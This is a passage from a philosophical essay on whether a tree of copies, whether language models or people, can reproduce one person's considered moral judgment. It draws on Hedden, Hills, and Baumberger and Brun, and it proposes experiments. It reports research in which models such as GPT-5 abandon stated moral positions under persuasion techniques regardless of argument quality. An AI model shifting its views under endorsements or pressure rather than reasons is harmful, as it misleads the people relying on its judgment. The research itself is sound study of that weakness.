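| Programs, no further models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of further models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored nothing on the documents because they did not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The result in the last column is more surprising, because those lists had about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and GPT-5 had room for 272,000. It still found almost none of the pairs, while a model that never had the whole list in its window found many of them. So having the whole in view does not guarantee that a thinker will compare its parts. If Hugh has a hundred commitments, there are 4,950 pairs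 to compare, and a tree may well compare them more thoroughly than he would in one long sitting.

More than half of the improvement on pairs came from letting GPT-5 write programs that couldn't call other models, so the tree accounts for only part of it. The question also included the condition that a pair had to meet, so the models only had to apply it. But two moral beliefs may conflict in a way that nobody has described yet, and the three answers about pigs and dogs conflict only when taken together.

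More levels do not always help. The score on code fell from 66 to 58 with the third level. The score on the pairs task rose steadily, but that task had only twenty questions, so the rise could partly be luck. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and tried deeper recursion. The models overthought and made redundant calls, which made them far slower and garbled the format of their answers. This resembles, on a small scale, Vaniver's worry that copies would prove the same lemma thousands of times.

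*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that learns to open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there, and return only the answer. The paper defines a function Π that takes everything written so far and returns the part the model can currently see. In the recursive model, Π returns only the context of the current subproblem. With a different Π, the same model would see the last few pages, or a condensed version of everything. A tree, a relay and a single long deliberation then differ only in Π, so they can be compared using the same model.

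Across these experiments, division worked best where somebody could judge a piece without knowing the rest. The position alone determines whether a move in the Towers of Hanoi is right, and a tip about drains can be judged on its own. Division worked worst where a piece's importance depended on something elsewhere, as with the terrorists' aliases or the heroine's bad day. Moral reflection involves both kinds of work. One copy can judge whether a principle implies a verdict, but judging whether the principle is worth what Hugh would have to give up for it requires knowing nearly all the rest.

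### Beliefs that shift in a long conversation

The patient thinker has problems too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them spend time on a related activity, then asked the question again in the same context. Some questions were moral dilemmas the researchers generated from 39 principles in the philosopher Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. Others were about whether to help with possibly unsafe requests.

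After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. GPT-5 changed its position even more often when the other model tried to persuade it with a particular technique. Reading had a smaller effect. On political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading long texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing its own research, so its political answers do not seem to change much by chance.

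Reflective equilibrium requires people to revise their beliefs when they meet good arguments, so changing an answer in a debate is not a fault in itself. But the quality of the arguments seems to have had little effect on whether the models changed their answers. GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7% of the time when the other model offered information and 64.4% of the time when it cited prominent people who agreed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its answer about 24% of the time whichever technique it faced. A thinker who responds to reasons should be more sensitive than these models were to the difference between information and endorsements.

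This counts in favour of starting fresh. In a tree, Hugh can give the arguments to a copy that has not sat through the debate and see whether they still convince it. One long deliberation offers no such check, because the thinker carries early influences through to the end. Fresh copies can still be swayed, though. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted mostly in the early rounds, so a copy that reads a few persuasive pages may shift as far as one that reads hundreds. It will also pass its conclusion up the tree, where Wentworth's selection process applies.

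Geng and colleagues always had the model talk to somebody or read something, so they did not test a model reflecting alone. They measured whether its answers changed, but not whether the new answers fitted together better than the old ones. Other tests of moral reasoning look at single judgments. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve leading models can take a moral principle and reason from it to a verdict about a situation. A model could do this well every time and still hold conflicting principles.

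### The same moral topic, both ways

None of these experiments gave a tree and one long deliberation the same moral topic and the same starting beliefs. None required anyone to decide which of several conflicting convictions to give up. The researchers who compared divided with undivided work also knew what a good result would look like. In a direct test, researchers would have to do at least part of the scoring without knowing that.

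A language model is the easiest thinker to test because every run can start from the same state. Researchers could write forty commitments about the treatment of animals and instruct the model to treat them as its own. The list would include hidden conflicts between pairs of commitments, among sets of three like the one about pigs and dogs, and among a few larger sets. The model would think for a million tokens per run, using a single context in one condition, a tree of 200 copies with 5,000 tokens each in another, and a relay of 200 copies in a third. In a fourth condition, it would read a million tokens on an unrelated subject and then answer the same questions, to show how much a long context changes the answers without reflection.

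Researchers could easily count the hidden conflicts that survive, and based on the evidence from recursive language models, the tree might well leave fewer. But this count would measure only whether the result is consistent. A tree could get a perfect score by dropping every commitment that causes a conflict, so the researchers would also have to ask which position the thinker would endorse.

They could do so by having each side read the other's work. Suppose the tree concludes that painless slaughter is permissible and the long deliberation concludes that it isn't. The top copy reads the full record of the long deliberation, and the long deliberator reads all the messages in the tree. If the top copy usually changes its mind and the long deliberator usually doesn't, the tree probably missed something that would have persuaded it. Because GPT-5 changed its mind so easily, both should also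 read an equally long but deliberately poor case, and persuasion should count only to the extent that it exceeds what the poor case achieves.

Each condition would need many runs, perhaps fifty. Rawls allowed that one person may have several equilibria, so the tree would fail only if it disagreed with the long deliberations more than they disagree among themselves. If it did, the researchers could let the top copy read everything the other copies had written instead of their summaries, with as much time as it needs. If this brought the verdicts together, the summaries caused the difference. If it did not, some copy lower in the tree discarded a consideration, as the workers who saw single reports discarded the stock exchange, or never noticed it.

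Such an experiment would cover explicit reasoning but not the slow training of moral feeling, because a model that reads a million tokens has not lived through anything. To study that training, researchers would need people. They could recruit a few hundred who give nearly the same answers to a long questionnaire on a topic such as the care of people with dementia. Some would each think about the topic for forty hours, spread over three months. The others would work in trees of forty people, with one hour each.

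Ought (2018) had already built some of the necessary software. The software limited how many characters could pass in and out of each person's workspace, and it let fully informed "oracles" answer routine sub-questions so that participants could spend their hour on the difficult ones. People with similar answers are still not copies, and their differences would make the comparison less precise. But the people who deliberate for three months could answer the questionnaire before and after every session. The researchers would then see how much of the change came from the forty hours of thinking, which a tree can try to reproduce, and how much came from the participants' lives between sessions.

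## Whose judgment the tree delivers

Suppose Hugh asks the tree about his mother, who has dementia and seems content in the nursing home she never wanted. The tree answers that she should stay, because her contentment today counts for more than a wish she no longer has. The answer is coherent and fits everything else Hugh believes, but it is hard to say whose judgment it is. Hugh never thought it through himself. A million copies worked on it, but each considered only a part, and the copy that wrote the answer took most of the rest on trust.

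### A person as a series of thinkers

One reason to call the verdict Hugh's is that he already shares his thinking with people he never meets, such as the Hughs of last year and yesterday. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden calls these momentary thinkers time-slices. He argues that rationality treats a person's relation to their own earlier slices much the same as their relation to other people. What they ought to believe depends directly only on their present state of mind, and they should treat their own past or future opinions the same way as anybody else's. Sarah Moss has defended a similar approach.

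Hedden begins with a physicist called Frank, who favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, at lunch and at tea, without learning anything in between. At a conference in Frankfurt, a dozen physicists favour a dozen interpretations. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because Frank has the same evidence all day, while the physicists have different evidence from one another. If they had the same evidence, they would also have to agree, so Hedden doesn't think the example shows that people must agree with themselves in a way that they need not agree with others.

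Another of his examples closely resembles HCH. A woman enters a machine in New York that destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers can argue about whether either duplicate is the same woman, but what the one in Los Angeles should believe when she learns something new depends only on her evidence. Similarly, a copy can work out what to think about the nursing home without knowing whether it is Hugh.

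A patient Hugh would also forget most of his reasons over forty years. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, imagines a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum is the murderer, and later tells the chief of police so without recalling the clues. Patient Hugh would often be in the same position, sure of his conclusions but remembering few of the grounds for them. If he may rely on those conclusions, it is unclear why the top copy should not rely on conclusions whose grounds it never saw. On this view, the tree differs from a long life only in how much one thinker passes on to the next.

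This defence of the tree lowers the standard for people. Suppose Hugh thinks a report has a 50% chance of being genuine, and that a claim is 75% likely to be true if it is. But if he learns the report is genuine, he will put the claim at only 65%. A bookmaker can offer him some bets today and, if the report turns out to be genuine, another one tomorrow. Each bet looks fair to Hugh when he accepts it, but together they lose him five dollars whatever happens. Some philosophers conclude that he is irrational. Hedden instead compares today's Hugh and tomorrow's Hugh to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose sensibly but do badly together. Anyone who thinks Hugh has made a mistake expects more unity from a person than Hedden does, and should expect more from the tree too.

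Hedden also assumes that a body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, which is why Frank can't rationally keep switching. Hedden doesn't assume this about preferences, since it is no more rational to prefer chocolate ice cream than vanilla. If Rawls was right that one person can have several equilibria, moral commitments may be more like preferences. Hugh could decide at breakfast to give up pork and decide at lunch that eating dogs is acceptable. Each position would be coherent, and his evidence would not make it irrational to keep switching between them.

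People normally deal with this by sticking to their decisions. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a university degree, which takes years and seems to need an intention that lasts as long. Copies can stick to a decision too, if an earlier copy's decision is passed on in a message. But they have to receive the message and go along with it, whereas Hugh only has to avoid changing his mind.

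### The diarist

Imagine a woman who wakes every morning with all her memories up to her fortieth birthday and none from after it. Each evening she writes her conclusions in a diary, and each morning she reads it. She spends ten years this way considering what adults owe their parents.

The view she reaches seems to be her own, since she chose the question and did all the thinking, and the diary shows how she got there. Yet her thoughts passed from one day to the next only as text, as they do in a relay of copies. So the lack of memory between copies does not by itself make the tree's verdict somebody else's.

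But the diarist has the same practical problem as the players in Ought's relay. Reading her notes will eventually leave her no time to think, so she will have to replace old entries with summaries, and later summarize the summaries. After ten years, she may have only the conclusion and a page of reasons. She would be more like the tree if ten duplicates of her each wrote a diary about a different part of the question and she read one page from each. The view would still be hers in some sense, but she could explain much less of it.

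Another difference would remain even with more reading time. On what Barnett calls the diary model, memory gives people evidence about what they used to think, much as testimony gives them evidence about what someone else thinks. He rejects this model because memory and a diary play different psychological roles, and he argues that this leads to differences in what people are justified in believing.

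The diarist's case suggests one such difference. Suppose she decides on a Tuesday that adults owe their parents much less than she had thought. With an ordinary memory, she would keep believing this until something changed her mind. Instead, she wakes on Wednesday with the view she held at forty and reads that she has given it up. She holds the old view until reading the diary persuades her again. This has to happen every morning, and on some mornings it may not.

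The diarist may feel that every entry is her own and still have to decide whether to believe it. Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, discusses a related case, a patient called R.B. whose memories reportedly lacked the usual sense of belonging to him. If that report is right, a memory can feel like someone else's and still be a memory.

### Taking a copy's word for it

The diarist is relying on testimony, and many philosophers are uneasy about testimony on moral questions. Most people would trust a stranger about the time of a train, but it seems strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable stranger said so. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several possible explanations: there is no moral knowledge, testimony cannot transmit it, people should judge from their own moral understanding, or relying on others harms their character.

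The explanation based on understanding matters most for the tree. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes Hills's account, in which people who understand a moral matter can explain it, follow someone else's explanation of it, and reach new verdicts on their own. Suppose the nursing home rings to say that Hugh's mother has started crying at night. Hugh can work out whether the crying changes anything if he understands why her contentment mattered, but if he knows only that she should stay, he has to ask the tree again. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's distinction between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one, as Hugh does through the tree.

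Understanding may also affect the moral worth of what he does. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this worry with Kant, who held that people should act from duty, not merely in accordance with it. If Hugh leaves his mother in the home just because the tree told him to, he may do the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right. He avoids this problem if he grasps those reasons, wherever he got them.

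*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on testimony bad. Hugh would gain nothing by ignoring a reliable answer. This is a good reply if he only has to decide what to do by Monday. It helps less if the tree is meant to define Hugh's considered judgment, because a method that is only better than nothing may be a poor definition of thinking something through.

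Whether the verdict is justified depends on who holds it. Beisbart and Brun (2024) say in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that justification is relative to a person and a time. The top copy may therefore be justified in its answer at the end of its day even if Hugh, who is one step further from the reasons, is not justified in accepting it when he reads it.

He doesn't have to repeat all the work, however. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that a position can be justified even if nobody reached it by adjusting judgments and principles step by step. It is enough that someone can reconstruct how such a process could have led there. Whoever holds the position must be able to make it sufficiently plausible that the position is in equilibrium. They must also be able to draw typical consequences from the theory and know roughly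 where it stops applying, but they need not derive every commitment from it.

Other copies could test the top copy for these abilities before it answers. They could give it twenty variations of the case, such as one where the mother no longer recognizes her son, or one where she made her request after nursing her own father. Other copies would already have spent a day on each variation and answered it. If the top copy usually gives the same answers for the same reasons, it has understood much of what they found. If it does little better than a copy that knows only the verdict, it is just passing the verdict on.

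But a copy could pass this test without holding the view. Baumberger and Brun point out that a historian of science can explain combustion in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released, without believing in it. A top copy might likewise apply a theory about past wishes correctly to all twenty cases while finding it unconvincing.

Baumberger and Brun also argue that people often cannot decide in advance how much precision to give up for simplicity, or how many convictions to give up for a better theory, and instead settle this through many small decisions. In the tree, thousands of copies make these decisions. One may give up a conviction for a small gain in simplicity while another refuses to give one up for a much larger gain. The top copy cannot defend the balance they struck without knowing what it is, and the copies may not all have struck the same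 one.

### Trusting a copy and trusting a stranger

Hedden's account implies that it makes no difference in itself whether a witness is oneself. His rule for trusting others concerns experts, whom he defines as people who are rational and have strictly more evidence than you do. If A is such an expert and is confident in a claim H to degree n, you should be too:

P(H | A is an expert with confidence n in H) = n.

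This explains why people should usually trust their later selves, who will know more, but not a later self who is drunk and feels fit to drive. A copy of Hugh is rarely an expert in this sense. The copy that spent a day reading about dementia knows more about it than the top copy does, but it has not seen what other copies learned about promises. So the top copy should not simply adopt its view, even if its reasoning was perfect.

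Still, Hugh knows more about a copy than he would about a stranger. He knows what it cared about when it started, what it means by words like "content", and that it isn't trying to sell him anything. Deferring to a copy on moral questions is much less bad than deferring to a stranger if the problem with deference is that one ends up living by someone else's values, but it is no better if the problem is that one ends up without understanding.

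A copy is also a poor check on Hugh's mistakes, because it probably shares them. Hedden notes that if Alice and then Bob tell you the same thing, Bob's word adds less once you learn he heard it from Alice. If fifty copies think that a person's old wish lapses once they no longer remember it, one nurse who disagrees may tell Hugh more than all fifty.

### A group made of one person

List and Pettit, whose work on courts showed how a group can contradict itself when its members don't, also argued that a group can be an agent in its own right. To keep its judgments consistent, a group may have to adopt a view that its members reject. If the workers in their safety device example decide each reason by majority vote and then follow the results, they will give up the pay rise although all three oppose it, which makes the decision the group's and not any member's.

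A tree could produce a verdict like this if copies score separate points and the top copy reports the total. In Hugh's case, every copy might think that his mother should come home while the scores favour the nursing home. But a copy of Hugh writes the final answer, and it can refuse an answer it finds unacceptable, though only if it judges the answer instead of just following a procedure.

How we count agents matters because two agents may disagree, but one agent shouldn't believe both a claim and its negation. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden concludes that there are vastly more agents than we usually notice, and that our purposes determine which ones we should pay attention to. If Hugh relies on the tree for a year, for questions about his mother, his will and how to vote, he has reason to treat it as one agent and expect its answers to be consistent. If he wants to know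 whether anyone has made up their mind about his mother, he should look at the top copy.

Philosophers have also tried to extend reflective equilibrium to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one method in which the public supplies judgments about cases and a philosopher does the theorizing. The philosopher seeks the equilibrium and can reject the public's judgments. A good tree could work the same way, with the top copy as the philosopher. The encyclopedia mentions the difficulty that people in reflective equilibrium adjust their own judgments as well as their principles, but the philosopher cannot adjust the public's. The tree has the same problem. The top copy can overrule another copy or send the question back, but it isn't revising its own judgment when it does either.

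So the verdict about the nursing home is Hugh's to the extent that the top copy could explain it, apply it to a new case and give it up if given a good reason. If no copy could do these things, the verdict is better called the group's. Even a coherent verdict is nobody's judgment if every copy would reject it on seeing the whole case.

### How the tree's judgment should differ

If the tree is a different kind of judge, its verdicts should differ from a patient Hugh's in predictable ways. They should stay closer to his starting outlook, because every copy begins there. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each copy in a relay moves its view a distance d through its own work, but keeps only a share w of the distance that its predecessor reports. After n copies, the relay's distance from the starting outlook is

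x = d(1 − wⁿ)/(1 − w).

If w is 0.9, forty copies get about 9.9d from the starting point, and no number of copies gets past 10d. A patient thinker who loses nothing would be 40d away by then. If the later copies only pass the view on, more than half of the change is gone after seven handovers. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, somebody chooses how much weight to give faithfulness to the initial commitments, but nobody chooses w.

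Copies might find the reports fully convincing, in which case w would be 1 and there would be no such effect. Researchers could test this with two people who disagree. The prediction is right if long deliberation brings the two closer together while trees made from them stay about as far apart as at the start, and wrong if the trees converge as much as the people do.

The tree will probably also favour considerations that people can put into words. A nurse's sense that a patient is frightened may never reach the top copy, or may reach it as a weak claim that a better-stated argument outweighs. But a bigot's disgust is also hard to turn into a convincing argument, so the tree can filter out prejudice in the same way. If this is right, trees and long deliberators will agree more often about pension rules than about how to break bad news. If they agree equally often about both, either messages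 convey more than they seem to, or the long deliberators were also relying mostly on what they could put into words.

Explicit principles are likely to count for more in a tree than for a single deliberator because they are short. One sentence can settle a thousand cases, and copies that follow it will not contradict one another even if they never see one another's work. A patient Hugh might end up without any principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reject moral theory altogether, and that the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgments at all levels of generality, without mentioning principles. On that definition, Hugh could be in equilibrium with thousands of small judgments and no theory, but those judgments would be hard to fit into a message. The prediction about trees would be wrong if copies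 passed on collections of cases instead of principles and ended up with as many exceptions to their principles as a single deliberator.

Finally, the tree should be less prone to slow drift. A buyer who accepts a coffee from a supplier, then a lunch and eventually a weekend away may never notice that his sense of what is acceptable has changed. Each fresh copy would compare the weekend with Hugh's original standards. Some critics of reflective equilibrium similarly object that a person's equilibrium can drift even when the relevant facts stay the same, and that the standard of justification drifts with it. But the messages between copies can also drift, as when one copy writes that a gift is "probably harmless" and the next shortens this to "harmless". Through such changes a relay can drift far even though every copy starts with the same standards. If relays drift as far as single deliberators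 do, starting afresh gives little protection.

### When an anchor helps

Critics have long objected that reflective equilibrium itself keeps people too close to where they started. Beisbart and Brun quote one who calls it "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". They reply that people must respect their earlier commitments only enough to avoid changing the subject. For example, a theory that implies promises have no force at all is no longer a theory of promises. Within that limit, people can make large changes to get a simpler or more widely applicable theory, or because of what they learn from other fields.

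The tree may be more conservative than this. Baumberger and Brun say that people should respect their input commitments, which include convictions that emerge during reflection as well as those they had at the start. The tree anchors Hugh especially to his initial convictions, since copies only read about the ones that emerge later.

This is a safeguard when Hugh has changed for reasons he would not endorse. Suppose he visits his mother less and less over the winter and gradually comes to believe that she doesn't notice. A fresh copy that reads "she doesn't notice whether I come" will probably ask how he knows. Hedden considers someone whose bias makes them forget the evidence against what they want to believe. He thinks the belief may be rational once the evidence and the bias are both gone, though the person is worse informed than before. A fresh copy can help if Hugh knew the forgotten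 evidence at the start.

The anchor does harm when the starting outlook is flawed and correcting it takes several steps. Take a man who grew up believing that homosexuality is unnatural, one of Beisbart and Brun's examples of a prejudice. A copy of him notices that wearing glasses is unnatural too, and gives up the argument from unnaturalness. Another copy then has to decide whether two men should be allowed to adopt a child. It reads the first copy's note and agrees, but still feels the old unease, so a weak argument against adoption seems stronger than it is. If the man had lived with the first conclusion for a year, his unease might have faded, and adoption might have seemed a small further step. In the tree, each copy has to overcome the unease at full strength.

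How far a view has moved does not show whether it has improved. Baumberger and Brun present a better test from Elgin's work, in which people who give up a commitment should be able to say why it seemed reasonable before. The man can explain that everyone around him shared the belief and that he had mistaken discomfort for an argument. A fresh copy can recognize this in itself. Hugh would have to write that visiting his mother was tiring and that this was why he stopped believing she noticed, and few copies would accept that. Someone good at rationalizing could still pass the test.

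Hugh could also read the tree's reasons, live with its conclusion for six months, and then let researchers make a new tree from the person he has become. This would allow some of the slow change that short-lived copies can't undergo, but also some of the drift that using them prevents.

### A different judgment that could be good enough

People who accept that the tree is a different kind of judge can still prefer it, because even a patient Hugh is an imperfect standard. After forty years he may be fond of his own theories and have forgotten the evidence for them. Beisbart and Brun treat full equilibrium as an ideal that real people can only approach, so a verdict that Hugh partly understands can be worth having.

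But this defence must give Hugh a reason to prefer the tree's judgment on the question at hand, knowing how it differs from his own. That reason cannot come only from the tree, because if Hugh asks whether his starting outlook is good enough to build on, every copy will use that outlook to answer. He needs people who started from a different outlook, such as a nurse who can read the tree's reasons and tell him what they leave out. The defence must also show that Hugh can learn enough from the tree to notice when its answer no longer applies.

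The defence is easiest to make for public questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that people who reach reflective equilibrium have justified their views only to themselves, and not to others with different judgments. If Hugh sits on a committee that decides how a hospital should ration care, he has to give reasons that other people can examine. The tree leaves out what nobody can put into words, which is partly an advantage here, since Hugh could not have expected the others to accept it.

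In his mother's case, Hugh doesn't have to convince a committee, and what matters most may be something he could notice in her room but not write down. He would do better to treat the tree's answer as advice and spend time with her before he decides.
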